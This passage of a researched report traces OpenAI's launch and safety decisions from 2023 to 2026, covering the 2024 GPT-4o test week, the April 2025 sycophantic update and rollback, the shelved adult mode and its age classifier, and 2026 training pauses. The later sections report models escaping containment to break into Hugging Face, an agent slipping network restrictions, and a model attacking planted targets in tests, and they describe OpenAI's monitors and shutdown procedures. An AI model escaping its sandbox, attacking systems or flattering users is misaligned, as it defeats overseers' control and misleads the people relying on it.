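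The safety board was only part of the case against Altman. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and much of the memo concerned how Altman treated other executives. According to Peters, Murati described her criticism as "completely management related". Mowshowitz argues that Altman was dismissed for dishonesty, and that Altman's allies spread a false story that safety advocates were trying to destroy the company. He considers the worst charge to be that Altman told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, when McCauley had not said so.

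Honesty and safety can't be fully separated, though, because directors can't oversee safety if they can't believe reports about which features passed review, whatever their views on AI risk. California Insider reported that board members cited both a pattern of lying and concerns about safety protocols as reasons for firing Altman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he was unconvinced and suggested that jealousy or miscommunication might have played a part. But David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert paid by Musk's side, said that if Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review and lied about needing one, a board could not accept it even if the model turned out to be safe.

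The directors could have made a stronger case. Sutskever called the process rushed and did not recall them discussing whether to interview the people named in his memo. A conversation with Kwon might have given them a second source for the Turbo allegation. Their evidence came largely from Murati, and by Mowshowitz's account they said little in public in order to protect her. Employees then backed Altman, who returned within days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

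### What became of the joint board

Neither company seems to have announced an end to the Deployment Safety Board. OpenAI said in its 2023 summit statement that it would use lessons from the GPT-4 review to design its Preparedness Framework, first published that December. In a February 2025 report on its voluntary safety commitments, OpenAI (2025) said that its Safety Advisory Group provided structured oversight and that the Safety and Security Committee, made up of OpenAI directors, oversaw major releases. Both bodies belong to OpenAI alone, so neither gives Microsoft a say in an OpenAI launch.

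## GPT-4o: a compressed safety test in 2024 and overruled testers in 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, the model that would power ChatGPT, in May 2024. The launch was the company's first big chance to use its new Preparedness Framework, but some staff complained that they had only a week to test the model for catastrophic risks. Eleven months later, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o even though some of its expert testers thought the new version felt wrong, a concern they could not express as a number. The update flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days.

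### One week of tests before a fixed date

The fullest account of the 2024 tests is a Washington Post report from that July. Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush a new testing procedure to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. Before the tests began, the company had already invited employees to a launch party.

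A representative of the Preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" but said a week had been enough to complete the tests. The team had done dry runs in the preceding weeks and had human evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so it could start as soon as it had the model. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. The company also promised to allow more time in future.

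These accounts are compatible, because a team can finish every planned test in a week and still have no time to look into an odd result. The employees who complained mostly expected GPT-4o to pass, so they were objecting to how OpenAI treated the procedure rather than warning that this model was dangerous.

The representative had also agreed on a fallback plan in April with company leaders, including Mira Murati. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This gave the testers something close to the power to block the newest version, but no power to delay the launch. The plan was sensible because a tester with bad news would not have had to ask the company to cancel its launch. But it could help only if the testers could find the problem within a week. A puzzling result that needed two more weeks of work would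 have been much harder to act on.

The Safety Advisory Group was also short of time, and the Preparedness team warned the group beforehand that it would have to analyse the results quickly. The group recommended rating GPT-4o borderline medium for persuasion and low in every other category, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*. The framework then in force would have stopped the launch only if a slower review had raised a rating to high.

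The week of compressed testing was also only part of the safety work. More than 100 outside red-teamers had access to versions of the model from early March to late June 2024, starting about two months before the launch and ending more than a month after it. Some of the later work may have been on the features OpenAI had held back.

Two former employees described a wider problem. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the dangers of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, spoke of a pattern of rushing safety work to meet shipping dates. He had left in February, before the disputed tests, so his remark is evidence of a general pattern more than of what happened that week.

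### What the lawsuits allege about Altman

Lawyers suing OpenAI have since gone further, alleging that Sam Altman personally overruled his safety staff. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide after discussing it with ChatGPT, sued in August 2025. They alleged that Altman had moved up the launch to compete with Google and that this "made proper safety testing impossible", the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. They also alleged that he had overruled staff who demanded more time for red-teaming, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*. Lawyers in another case repeated the accusation in Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and also alleged that OpenAI had compressed months of safety testing into one week.

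If staff refused to approve the model and Altman shipped it anyway, he overrode them. The Post reported only that leaders set a launch date, employees complained, and the tests went ahead in the time available. The 2026 complaint quotes the Post's source on the launch party, so the two accounts are not fully independent. The dates of the outside red-teaming also make the claim that "months" of testing were squeezed into "one week" look exaggerated.

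OpenAI replied in court that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental-health testing before release, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. Staff had complained about the week given to the Preparedness tests, which check for catastrophic dangers, not harm to a user's mental health. A second week of those tests would probably not have revealed how the model talks to a suicidal teenager over several months. The dispute over the test week is better evidence of how OpenAI treated a deadline than of what caused the harm in these cases.

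### How an update learned to flatter

The 2025 decision is easier to reconstruct because OpenAI published a detailed post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. Sycophancy here means telling users what they want to hear, including agreeing with their doubts or encouraging their anger. Willison (2025), a software developer, had found OpenAI's first statement thin but compared this longer one to a good report on a computer outage.

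By then OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. For each one, engineers tested many small changes separately, combined them into one model and evaluated the result. The reward signals used in reinforcement learning include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and the weight on each signal affects how the model behaves.

In April, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Giving such a signal too much weight can favor flattery. In a hypothetical example, the main signal scores an honest answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 10% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.67 to 0.54. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.66 to 0.58.

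OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check, although each had looked beneficial alone. Testing the changes one at a time could not have shown their combined effect.

*Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, ziyunli's notes on a Wall Street Journal article, quotes a passage saying that GPT-4o was trained heavily on which of two answers users preferred. The model's popularity led engineers to keep relying on such signals in later updates, even though some employees had already warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

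### What the testers sensed and what the numbers showed

The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees to describe how OpenAI chose the update. Engineers built many candidates and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users given a new version with those of other users. A version that staff called HH was the clear winner.

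| Check | Result for the April update | Role in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts | Generally good | An estimate of how useful the model would be |
| Safety evaluations | HH was among the best candidates | Could block a launch, mostly over help for malicious users |
| A/B tests | Users preferred HH and were more likely to return daily | The main reason to launch |
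| Hands-on testing by experts, or "vibe checks" | Some testers felt the model was slightly off | Advice |

OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems. Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI did test for deception and hallucination (making things up), but it used the results more to track progress than to stop launches.

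Accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on tests and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. A member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team had said HH felt off, was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledged that staff had discussed the risk "for a while", so the channel may have been part of that wider discussion rather than the formal review. If the team did describe the problem this precisely, "slightly off" understates its warning.

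The Model Behavior team shapes the model and does not build classifiers, so it is closer to the training team than to the safeguards team. The people who disagreed all worked on making ChatGPT better, and the doubters had no separate safety process to take their concerns to. Sycophancy was not one of the Preparedness Framework's tracked risks.

It is also unclear who made the final decision. OpenAI wrote only that "we decided to launch" because of positive signals from users. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but the Times did not report that he alone approved it. Whoever approved it, the testers could only make recommendations.

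### Five days from launch to rollback

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished on Friday. Altman announced that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users began complaining right away. One asked, as a joke, whether a café selling soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. On Tuesday afternoon Altman said the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users should get it later that day, Fortune reported.

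OpenAI reversed the launch in a day, but it could not take back the advice users had already received. Its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. The restored version, called GG, dated from late March and was also too flattering, as Altman acknowledged when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because returning to an older version would have meant losing GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

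### Weighing unease against good scores

The people who approved the update had to weigh favourable measurements against testers' feeling that something was wrong. Such feelings are often mistaken, but these measurements could not detect the problem, so they were little reason to dismiss the testers' concern.

Suppose a company builds 1,000 updates, and 100 have a serious flaw in behaviour that its evaluations cannot detect. Testers warn about 70 of the flawed updates, but also about 180 of the 900 sound ones, because people often dislike a change of tone. Only 28% of the 250 warnings are correct, so a manager who ignores one will be right almost three times out of four, and may soon stop paying attention to warnings.

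Good evaluation scores do not lower the 28%, because the flawed updates score just as well as the sound ones. Success in an A/B test may even raise it. People tend to like flattery, so suppose 80% of the flawed updates with warnings win their A/B tests, compared with half of the sound ones. The winners then include 56 flawed updates and 90 sound ones, and the chance of a flaw rises to 38%. So the user data that reassured OpenAI could have been a reason to take the testers more seriously.

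OpenAI's A/B metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company had just added to the model's training. A win on those ratings was good evidence that the training had produced answers people liked, but not that the answers were good for them.

Averages also hide rare harms. Later in 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, an A/B test with 100,000 people would include about 70 such users. Their ratings would hardly change the average, and someone with a delusion may give a high rating to a chatbot that confirms it. In September 2026, OpenAI added a related point about a different kind of test to the GPT-6 Astra system card, writing that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

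Even with a 38% chance of a flaw, the update in the example is probably sound. But if a week's delay would let the company find and fix any flaw, waiting makes sense when launching a flawed update would do more than about 2.6 times as much harm as the delay.

### The case for shipping

OpenAI had a respectable argument for launching in April 2025. Only some of the testers had doubts, and by the company's account those doubts were mild and partly about style. The update had done well on safety evaluations, and ordinary users preferred it in A/B tests. If a company holds back every update that a few experienced employees dislike, their taste determines how a chatbot talks to hundreds of millions of people who may want something else.

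The best part of the argument is that OpenAI could undo the launch, and nobody had identified a danger on the scale of a bioweapon. Releasing an update and watching it closely is a good way to find problems that no one has thought to measure, and OpenAI recognised this one after only two days of wide use.

But this is a better argument for a larger trial than for a full release. OpenAI went from a small test to all its users in about a day. It could have stopped at 5% of users for a week and read their complaints as well as counting their ratings. It could also have asked the uneasy testers for examples and built a quick test from them, such as giving the old and new versions the same fifty bad business plans and comparing the praise. The company already had a standard to test against, since avoiding flattery was part of its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave.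 The decision to ship looks fairly careless if OpenAI could have spent a few days on this work, though it looks defensible if the only alternative was to withhold the update indefinitely.

### The promise to block launches on qualitative evidence

OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised several changes to its process.

| Promise of 2 May 2025 | What OpenAI left open |
|---|---|
| Explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch, and treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block | Who approves it, and who can overrule a refusal |
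| Block on indirect measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B results look good | How serious or widely shared a worry must be |
| Give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision | How much more |
| Add sycophancy tests, improve offline evaluations and A/B tests, and check behaviour better against the Model Spec | What score a model needs |
| Let volunteers try some models in an early "alpha" phase | Which models |
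| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | How much detail to give |

The promise to block on qualitative signals is the most important, because it means OpenAI can block a launch without a bad score. But OpenAI did not give the testers the power to veto a launch, or even to delay one. The people who chose to ship in April could still be the ones who decide whether a concern is serious enough to block a launch. OpenAI also promised to weigh qualitative and quantitative evidence together, which it had arguably already done when it considered the testers' doubts and launched anyway. The rule would be stronger if a named person could delay an update for a few days on a hunch while staff tried to devise a test for it.

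By its next major launch, OpenAI had started measuring sycophancy. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 7 August, the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 on a fixed set of conversations, where lower is better. GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests of the main model, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

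These are large improvements, though training a model on a sycophancy score may also teach it forms of flattery that the scorer misses. They do not show that an unmeasured concern can stop a launch. The card's section on sycophancy gives no pass mark and describes no objections from testers. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI disclosed that the main model did worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, by statistically significant amounts. Its reviewers judged the sexual-exploitation failures low in severity, and it released the model with a promise to improve both. Those failures involve content rules rather than personality, but OpenAI had measured them and still launched the model before fixing them.

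In October 2025, OpenAI published new evaluations for emotional reliance and mental health. The Raine family's lawyers had criticised the GPT-5 card for testing safety almost entirely with isolated prompts. That criticism is not quite fair, since OpenAI described one of its main test sets as highly multi-turn, meaning it contains long exchanges. But Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist whose laboratory helped test GPT-5 that month, found that although the model's individual answers about mental health had improved, it could not detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation.

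That same October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. He said the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, according to four employees, and an accompanying memo included a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A tester who objected that the next update was too eager to please would have been opposing a change that might help the company reach that goal.

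OpenAI may have used the rule without telling anyone. If testers persuade the company to drop a candidate like HH and ship a different one, the public sees only an ordinary update. The system cards would be better evidence if they listed the behavioural concerns testers raised before each launch and what OpenAI did about them.

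## ChatGPT's adult mode: a launch that depended on an age classifier

The testers who doubted the GPT-4o update could not quantify their concern, but in a later dispute over whether to let adults have sexual conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI had measured the share of minors that an age classifier mistook for adults. Sam Altman announced the feature, usually called adult mode, in October 2025 and promised it for December. OpenAI postponed it twice and then shelved it in March 2026. It still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

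### From a December launch to no date

A month before the announcement, Altman (2025) explained his reasoning in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*. He wrote that an adult who asks ChatGPT for flirtatious talk should get it and a teenager should not. OpenAI would treat anyone whose age was in doubt as under 18. The plan depended on telling adults from teenagers, and OpenAI was still building the system to do that.

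Altman's October post on X promised "erotica for verified adults". Semafor's *OpenAI reverses policy to allow erotica on ChatGPT* (2025) cites several people who said the remark was unplanned and surprised the company's press team. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says Altman gave employees no warning and that OpenAI had introduced an advisory council on wellbeing only hours earlier. So the feature had a public launch date before the people building its protections could know whether those protections would be ready.

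| When | Planned launch | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | December 2025 | OpenAI should "treat adults like adults" |
| December 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Age prediction had to improve first |
| Early March 2026 | No date | Other work was a higher priority for more users |
| Late March 2026 | On hold indefinitely | OpenAI wanted long-term research on sexual chats and emotional attachment |

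Of the reasons OpenAI gave for delaying adult mode, only the one from December was a condition that someone could test. Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's chief executive of applications, told reporters that the company wanted to identify teenagers and "not mis-identify adults" before it launched the feature, as The Verge reported in *ChatGPT’s ‘adult mode’ is expected to debut in Q1 2026*. OpenAI does not seem to have published the error rate it would accept. By early March, its spokesperson was citing improvements to ChatGPT's intelligence and personality instead, and said that getting adult mode right would "take more time", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*.

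### How OpenAI predicts age

An age classifier has to estimate a person's age from indirect signs, whereas Anthropic's classifiers for weapons-related misuse analyze the messages themselves. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), published as the system rolled out in January, lists how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics a person talks about. Any of these signs can mislead, since a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old in the same school may use ChatGPT at the same hours for the same homework.

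Teenagers who give their real age when they sign up get extra protections automatically, so the classifier matters most for those who lie. If the classifier estimates that a user may be under 18, or has too little information to tell, ChatGPT applies the teen protections, which reduce sexual role play and graphic violence, among other things. An adult who is given these protections can verify their age with a selfie or an identity document through Persona, an outside company. Once Persona confirms that they are an adult, ChatGPT removes the protections and OpenAI stops predicting their age.

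A minor misclassified as an adult has no reason to report the mistake. OpenAI updates its age estimates over time, so a later prediction may correct it, but until then the minor has an adult's access.

In March 2026 the Journal reported, according to The Decoder, that the system had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* dates the figure to "one point", so it may describe an early version. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) puts the error rate above 10% without separating minors classified as adults from adults classified as minors. OpenAI gives no error rates in its January post or on its help page. The 12% may refer to all minors or only to those who had not given their real age, in which case the classifier would miss a smaller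 share of minors overall.

### One million minors at three thresholds

The Journal reported that about 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week. If the system misclassified 12% of them as adults, as many as 12 million minors could have opened adult mode, though presumably many would not have tried.

OpenAI could catch more minors by applying the teen protections at a lower level of suspicion, but it would then misplace more adults. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in March 2026, or roughly eight adults for every minor. Suppose the setting that misses 12% of minors also misplaces 5% of adults, a figure invented for this example. If the scores of minors and adults form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, stricter settings would have these results:

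| Setting | Minors treated as adults, out of 1 million | Adults treated as minors, out of 8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Misses 12% of minors | 120,000 | 400,000 (5%) |
| Misses 4% | 40,000 | about 1.1 million (14%) |
| Misses 1% | 10,000 | about 2.5 million (31%) |

Lowering the share of minors who get through from 12% to 4% misclassifies about nine more adults as minors for each extra minor caught. Lowering it from 4% to 1% misclassifies about 45, because most of the minors still getting through at that point look very much like adults. A better classifier would reduce both errors, which is why Simo wanted more time to work on it.

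At the first setting, adults make up more than 98% of the people with access, but one minor in eight gets in. In a launch dispute, the side that wants to ship could cite the first figure, and the side that wants to wait could cite the second. The second matters more if the harm falls on the minors.

Some mistakes are also easier to fix than others. A misplaced adult can usually regain full access with a selfie, which is a reason for a strict setting. But teen protections apply across ChatGPT, so a strict setting would also inconvenience millions of adults with no interest in erotica. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults who had been put in teen mode and thought proving their age invaded their privacy.

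OpenAI could have avoided much of this trade-off by using the classifier for general protections and requiring everyone who wanted erotica to verify their age with Persona. The classifier's 12% error rate would then have mattered much less. The phrase "verified adults" sounds like a promise to require such checks. A determined teenager might still borrow an older sibling's face or passport, and many adults would dislike having to identify themselves to get sexual content. But Altman had already written that asking for identification in some cases was a privacy compromise worth making.

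The same error rate can be acceptable for one purpose and not for another. A classifier that catches 88% of minors is a clear gain when OpenAI uses it to add protections, because without it minors who lied about their age would have none. Adult mode, however, would have given the minors the classifier missed access to material ChatGPT had not previously offered them. After shelving adult mode, OpenAI kept using the classifier to add protections. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was moving every user it could identify as under 18 into a version without romantic language.

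OpenAI also had a technical problem that even a perfect age classifier would not have solved. The company had trained its models to avoid erotica and now had to train them to produce it, while still refusing anything that involved children or a lack of consent. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had difficulty with this and with removing bestiality and incest, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*. OpenAI planned to limit the first release to text, so the problem would not have extended to images, voice or video.

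### Who objected, and the case for launching

The wellbeing council, made up of eight outside researchers and experts, raised the most organised objection. When OpenAI briefed them in January 2026, they unanimously opposed the plan. They argued that AI erotica could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access it. One member, referring to users who had died by suicide after becoming attached to the chatbot, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it intended to go ahead.

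The council could only make recommendations. When OpenAI introduced it, the company wrote that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make". The project continued after the January vote, and when OpenAI announced the delay in March, it said it still planned to launch.

Employees raised concerns about compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme content and the loss of real relationships. Some questioned whether the product fitted OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. Business Today (2026) reported that a former senior employee told the Financial Times the issue had contributed to their decision to leave. "AI shouldn’t replace your friends or your family," this person said. Investors objected that the feature might earn too little to justify the damage to OpenAI's reputation.

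Altman answered his first critics, including the billionaire Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, by writing that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and comparing the plan to age limits for films (Fortune, 2025). There was plainly demand. A second Fortune article (2025) cited a survey of 6,000 regular AI users in which companionship and therapy was the most common use, and xAI already offered a sexualised character in Grok. A supporter of the launch could argue that adults would otherwise go to services with weaker protections, and that teenagers would follow them. This is a reasonable argument for letting adults choose, but it doesn't justify a launch by a company that cannot yet tell who is an adult.

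### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, was among those who opposed adult mode inside the company. OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026, after a leave of absence. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*, the Journal, which broke the story, reported that OpenAI had told her the reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague. TechSpot reported OpenAI's position that the dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

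"The allegation that I discriminated against anyone is absolutely false," Beiermeister told the newspaper. In that statement, she disputed the reason OpenAI gave but did not offer another.

The order of events fits either account. She had objected to the feature and OpenAI still planned to launch it, but a colleague could have complained at the same time for unrelated reasons. The complaint, its date and the findings of any investigation would be much better evidence than the timing, but neither side seems to have published them.

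Even if OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister for the reason it gave, the dismissal could have affected later launch disputes, because colleagues who knew only that she had objected and then lost her job might have become more cautious. Her role in deciding what users may do with ChatGPT put her close to the safeguards team, but nobody has reported that she had, or tried to use, the power to block adult mode.

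### What held the launch back

No published rule required OpenAI to stop. Sexual content is not a tracked risk under the Preparedness Framework, so the Safety Advisory Group did not have to review the feature. The board's Safety and Security Committee could have blocked it under the October 2025 commitments, but no report seems to credit the committee with doing so. Simo put the launch on hold pending better age prediction, and OpenAI itself judged whether it had met that condition.

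The classifier explains the first postponement well. Simo gave that reason publicly in December, three months before the 12% figure came out, so she was not responding to a leak. It explains the indefinite shelving less well, because OpenAI still intended to launch when the Journal published the figure in March, then dropped the plan within weeks.

Commercial priorities fit the March timing better. OpenAI closed its video app Sora and scaled back shopping inside ChatGPT in the same few days, according to Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026). Neither product depended on recognising teenagers as adult mode did. Gus Hurwitz, a technology policy researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told Axios that he would look at the decision first as "a pure business decision", because a company seeking investors does not want legal or political uncertainty. Yet Altman had expected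 erotica to increase growth and revenue, so either the business case must have weakened between October and March or OpenAI must have come to expect the risks to cost more.

Outside pressure probably contributed to that. Axios reported that investors were alarmed after Grok produced illegal sexual images of children, and Jessica Ji of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that public pressure over children's safety and mental health had grown continuously since Altman's announcement. These worries are hard to separate from the classifier, because a feature that lets in one minor in eight is a legal and reputational risk. The safeguards team's measurement may therefore have had the most influence once investors saw the error rate as a threat to the company's value.

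The explanations differ on whether OpenAI would have launched in March if the classifier had missed only 1% of minors. If it would have, the classifier held the launch back; otherwise, the business decision or the objections would have stopped it anyway. Settling this would require the company's internal record of the decision, including its target error rate and who proposed shelving the feature. OpenAI confirmed to the Financial Times that the feature was on hold but did not name the person who made the decision.

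OpenAI's stated reason for waiting has also become harder to check. If OpenAI had set a target for the age classifier, anyone with the test data could see whether the classifier had reached it. The company is now waiting for long-term research into emotional attachment, which has no obvious end point, and has not said what result would allow adult mode to launch or rule it out for good.

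## OpenAI in 2026: training and releases held back for monitoring

In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing for cyberattack skills got past the controls isolating them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese account of OpenAI's publications. Even an absolute veto over launches could not have prevented the break-in, because it did not involve a launch. OpenAI has since halted training twice and added safety reviews at earlier stages. It has published the conditions for restarting work in some detail, but it does not seem to have named the person who ordered either halt.

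### Two weeks without reinforcement learning

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to execute code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one to decide which could restart. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and announced the pause on 18 August, when it was over.

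*OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) dates the start of the pause to late July, though OpenAI did not answer when Shepparton News asked when it had begun. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) points out that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had committed the company to pausing development once a model reached the Critical level. But OpenAI concluded only on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. If the pause began in late July, someone at OpenAI chose to stop training before that rule was triggered.

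The rule did apply to the next model, Astra. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and was pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to more secure environments first, and on 18 August a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting to move.

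Before returning to full speed, OpenAI wanted to fix gaps in its monitoring, among other things. Before the incident, it had concentrated its monitoring on staff use and its largest reinforcement learning runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models, close to the 23.7% that Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers added.

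If the monitor detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is the clearest authority to stop work that OpenAI has publicly given staff below the chief executive, and it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. But the research team shares this authority, and OpenAI did not specify whether the safety team could act if the researchers disagreed.

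The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer. Before starting it, OpenAI wanted to study the model's behaviour in smaller runs, validate its safeguards and collect more evidence of alignment. It started the run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, and kept some smaller experiments on hold. An engineer can check whether a monitor covers every run, but someone has to judge how much evidence of alignment is enough. OpenAI does not seem to have published the standard it used or who decided that the run met it.

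### Astra reaches Critical

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark that tests writing attacks for known software flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it turned unknown flaws in a hardened browser into a working attack.

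According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI released Astra two days later, 27 days after first disclosing that the model might be Critical. The designation had delayed the release somewhat, and OpenAI accepted stricter launch restrictions than it wanted in the long run. At first, only a small group of testers got Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, and OpenAI warned other users that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

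The most relevant evidence for release came from a test modelled on the July incident. OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems to see whether they would attack those instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards applied to customers' requests, went after the targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This was a large improvement on a kind of failure that OpenAI already knew about and had just trained against. A safeguards lead could accept the result and still want more time to look for failures nobody had thought of, but the framework set no minimum period for that search.

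### The escape of 20 September

On 20 September, during a training task that involved searching for information, an agent found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and someone had to stop the run by hand about two and a half hours later.

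The August procedure gave staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so if it applied here, staff took about five times as long as OpenAI expected. They may have spent that time investigating the alert, finding a way to stop the run, or waiting for permission. A faster off switch would fix only the delay in finding a way to stop the run. On paper, the safety, security and research teams could pause a run, but in the first publicly known case after the procedure came out, the run continued for hours.

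OpenAI's safety case for the training run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded, according to the incident report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. OpenAI stopped the affected run and then all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

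The safety case may have made the decision easier, because nobody had to show that this particular agent was dangerous. If other runs relied on the same network restrictions, the argument for continuing them was weaker too, even though a few questions to a chatbot look harmless and a training team could reasonably have called them a minor bug.

OpenAI later said the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. The incident report indicates that the wider halt came after OpenAI stopped the first run. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the decision to Friday 25 September. If that date is right, other powerful models may have kept training for up to five days after the escape. OpenAI may instead have stopped them earlier and announced it that Friday.

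The conditions for resuming were more specific than in August. OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming of the system. It added two independent layers of blocking, so that one mistake would no longer be enough to let a model out. It also decided not to resume training the model involved at all and planned a new run with better alignment. This discarded work that had already been paid for, which a training team would be unlikely to propose without a good reason.

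### Who ordered the halts

| What stopped | When | Condition for restarting | Who explained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, probably from late July | Harder-to-escape research environments and wider monitoring | Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Validated safeguards and more evidence of alignment | OpenAI, without naming a decision-maker |
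| Astra work below the new security standard | From 7 August, with some still waiting on 18 August | A move to a more secure environment | OpenAI, without naming a decision-maker |
| Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | 20 September to 1 October, by OpenAI's dates | A confirmed fix and further red-teaming | Micah Carroll, RSI Preparedness Lead |

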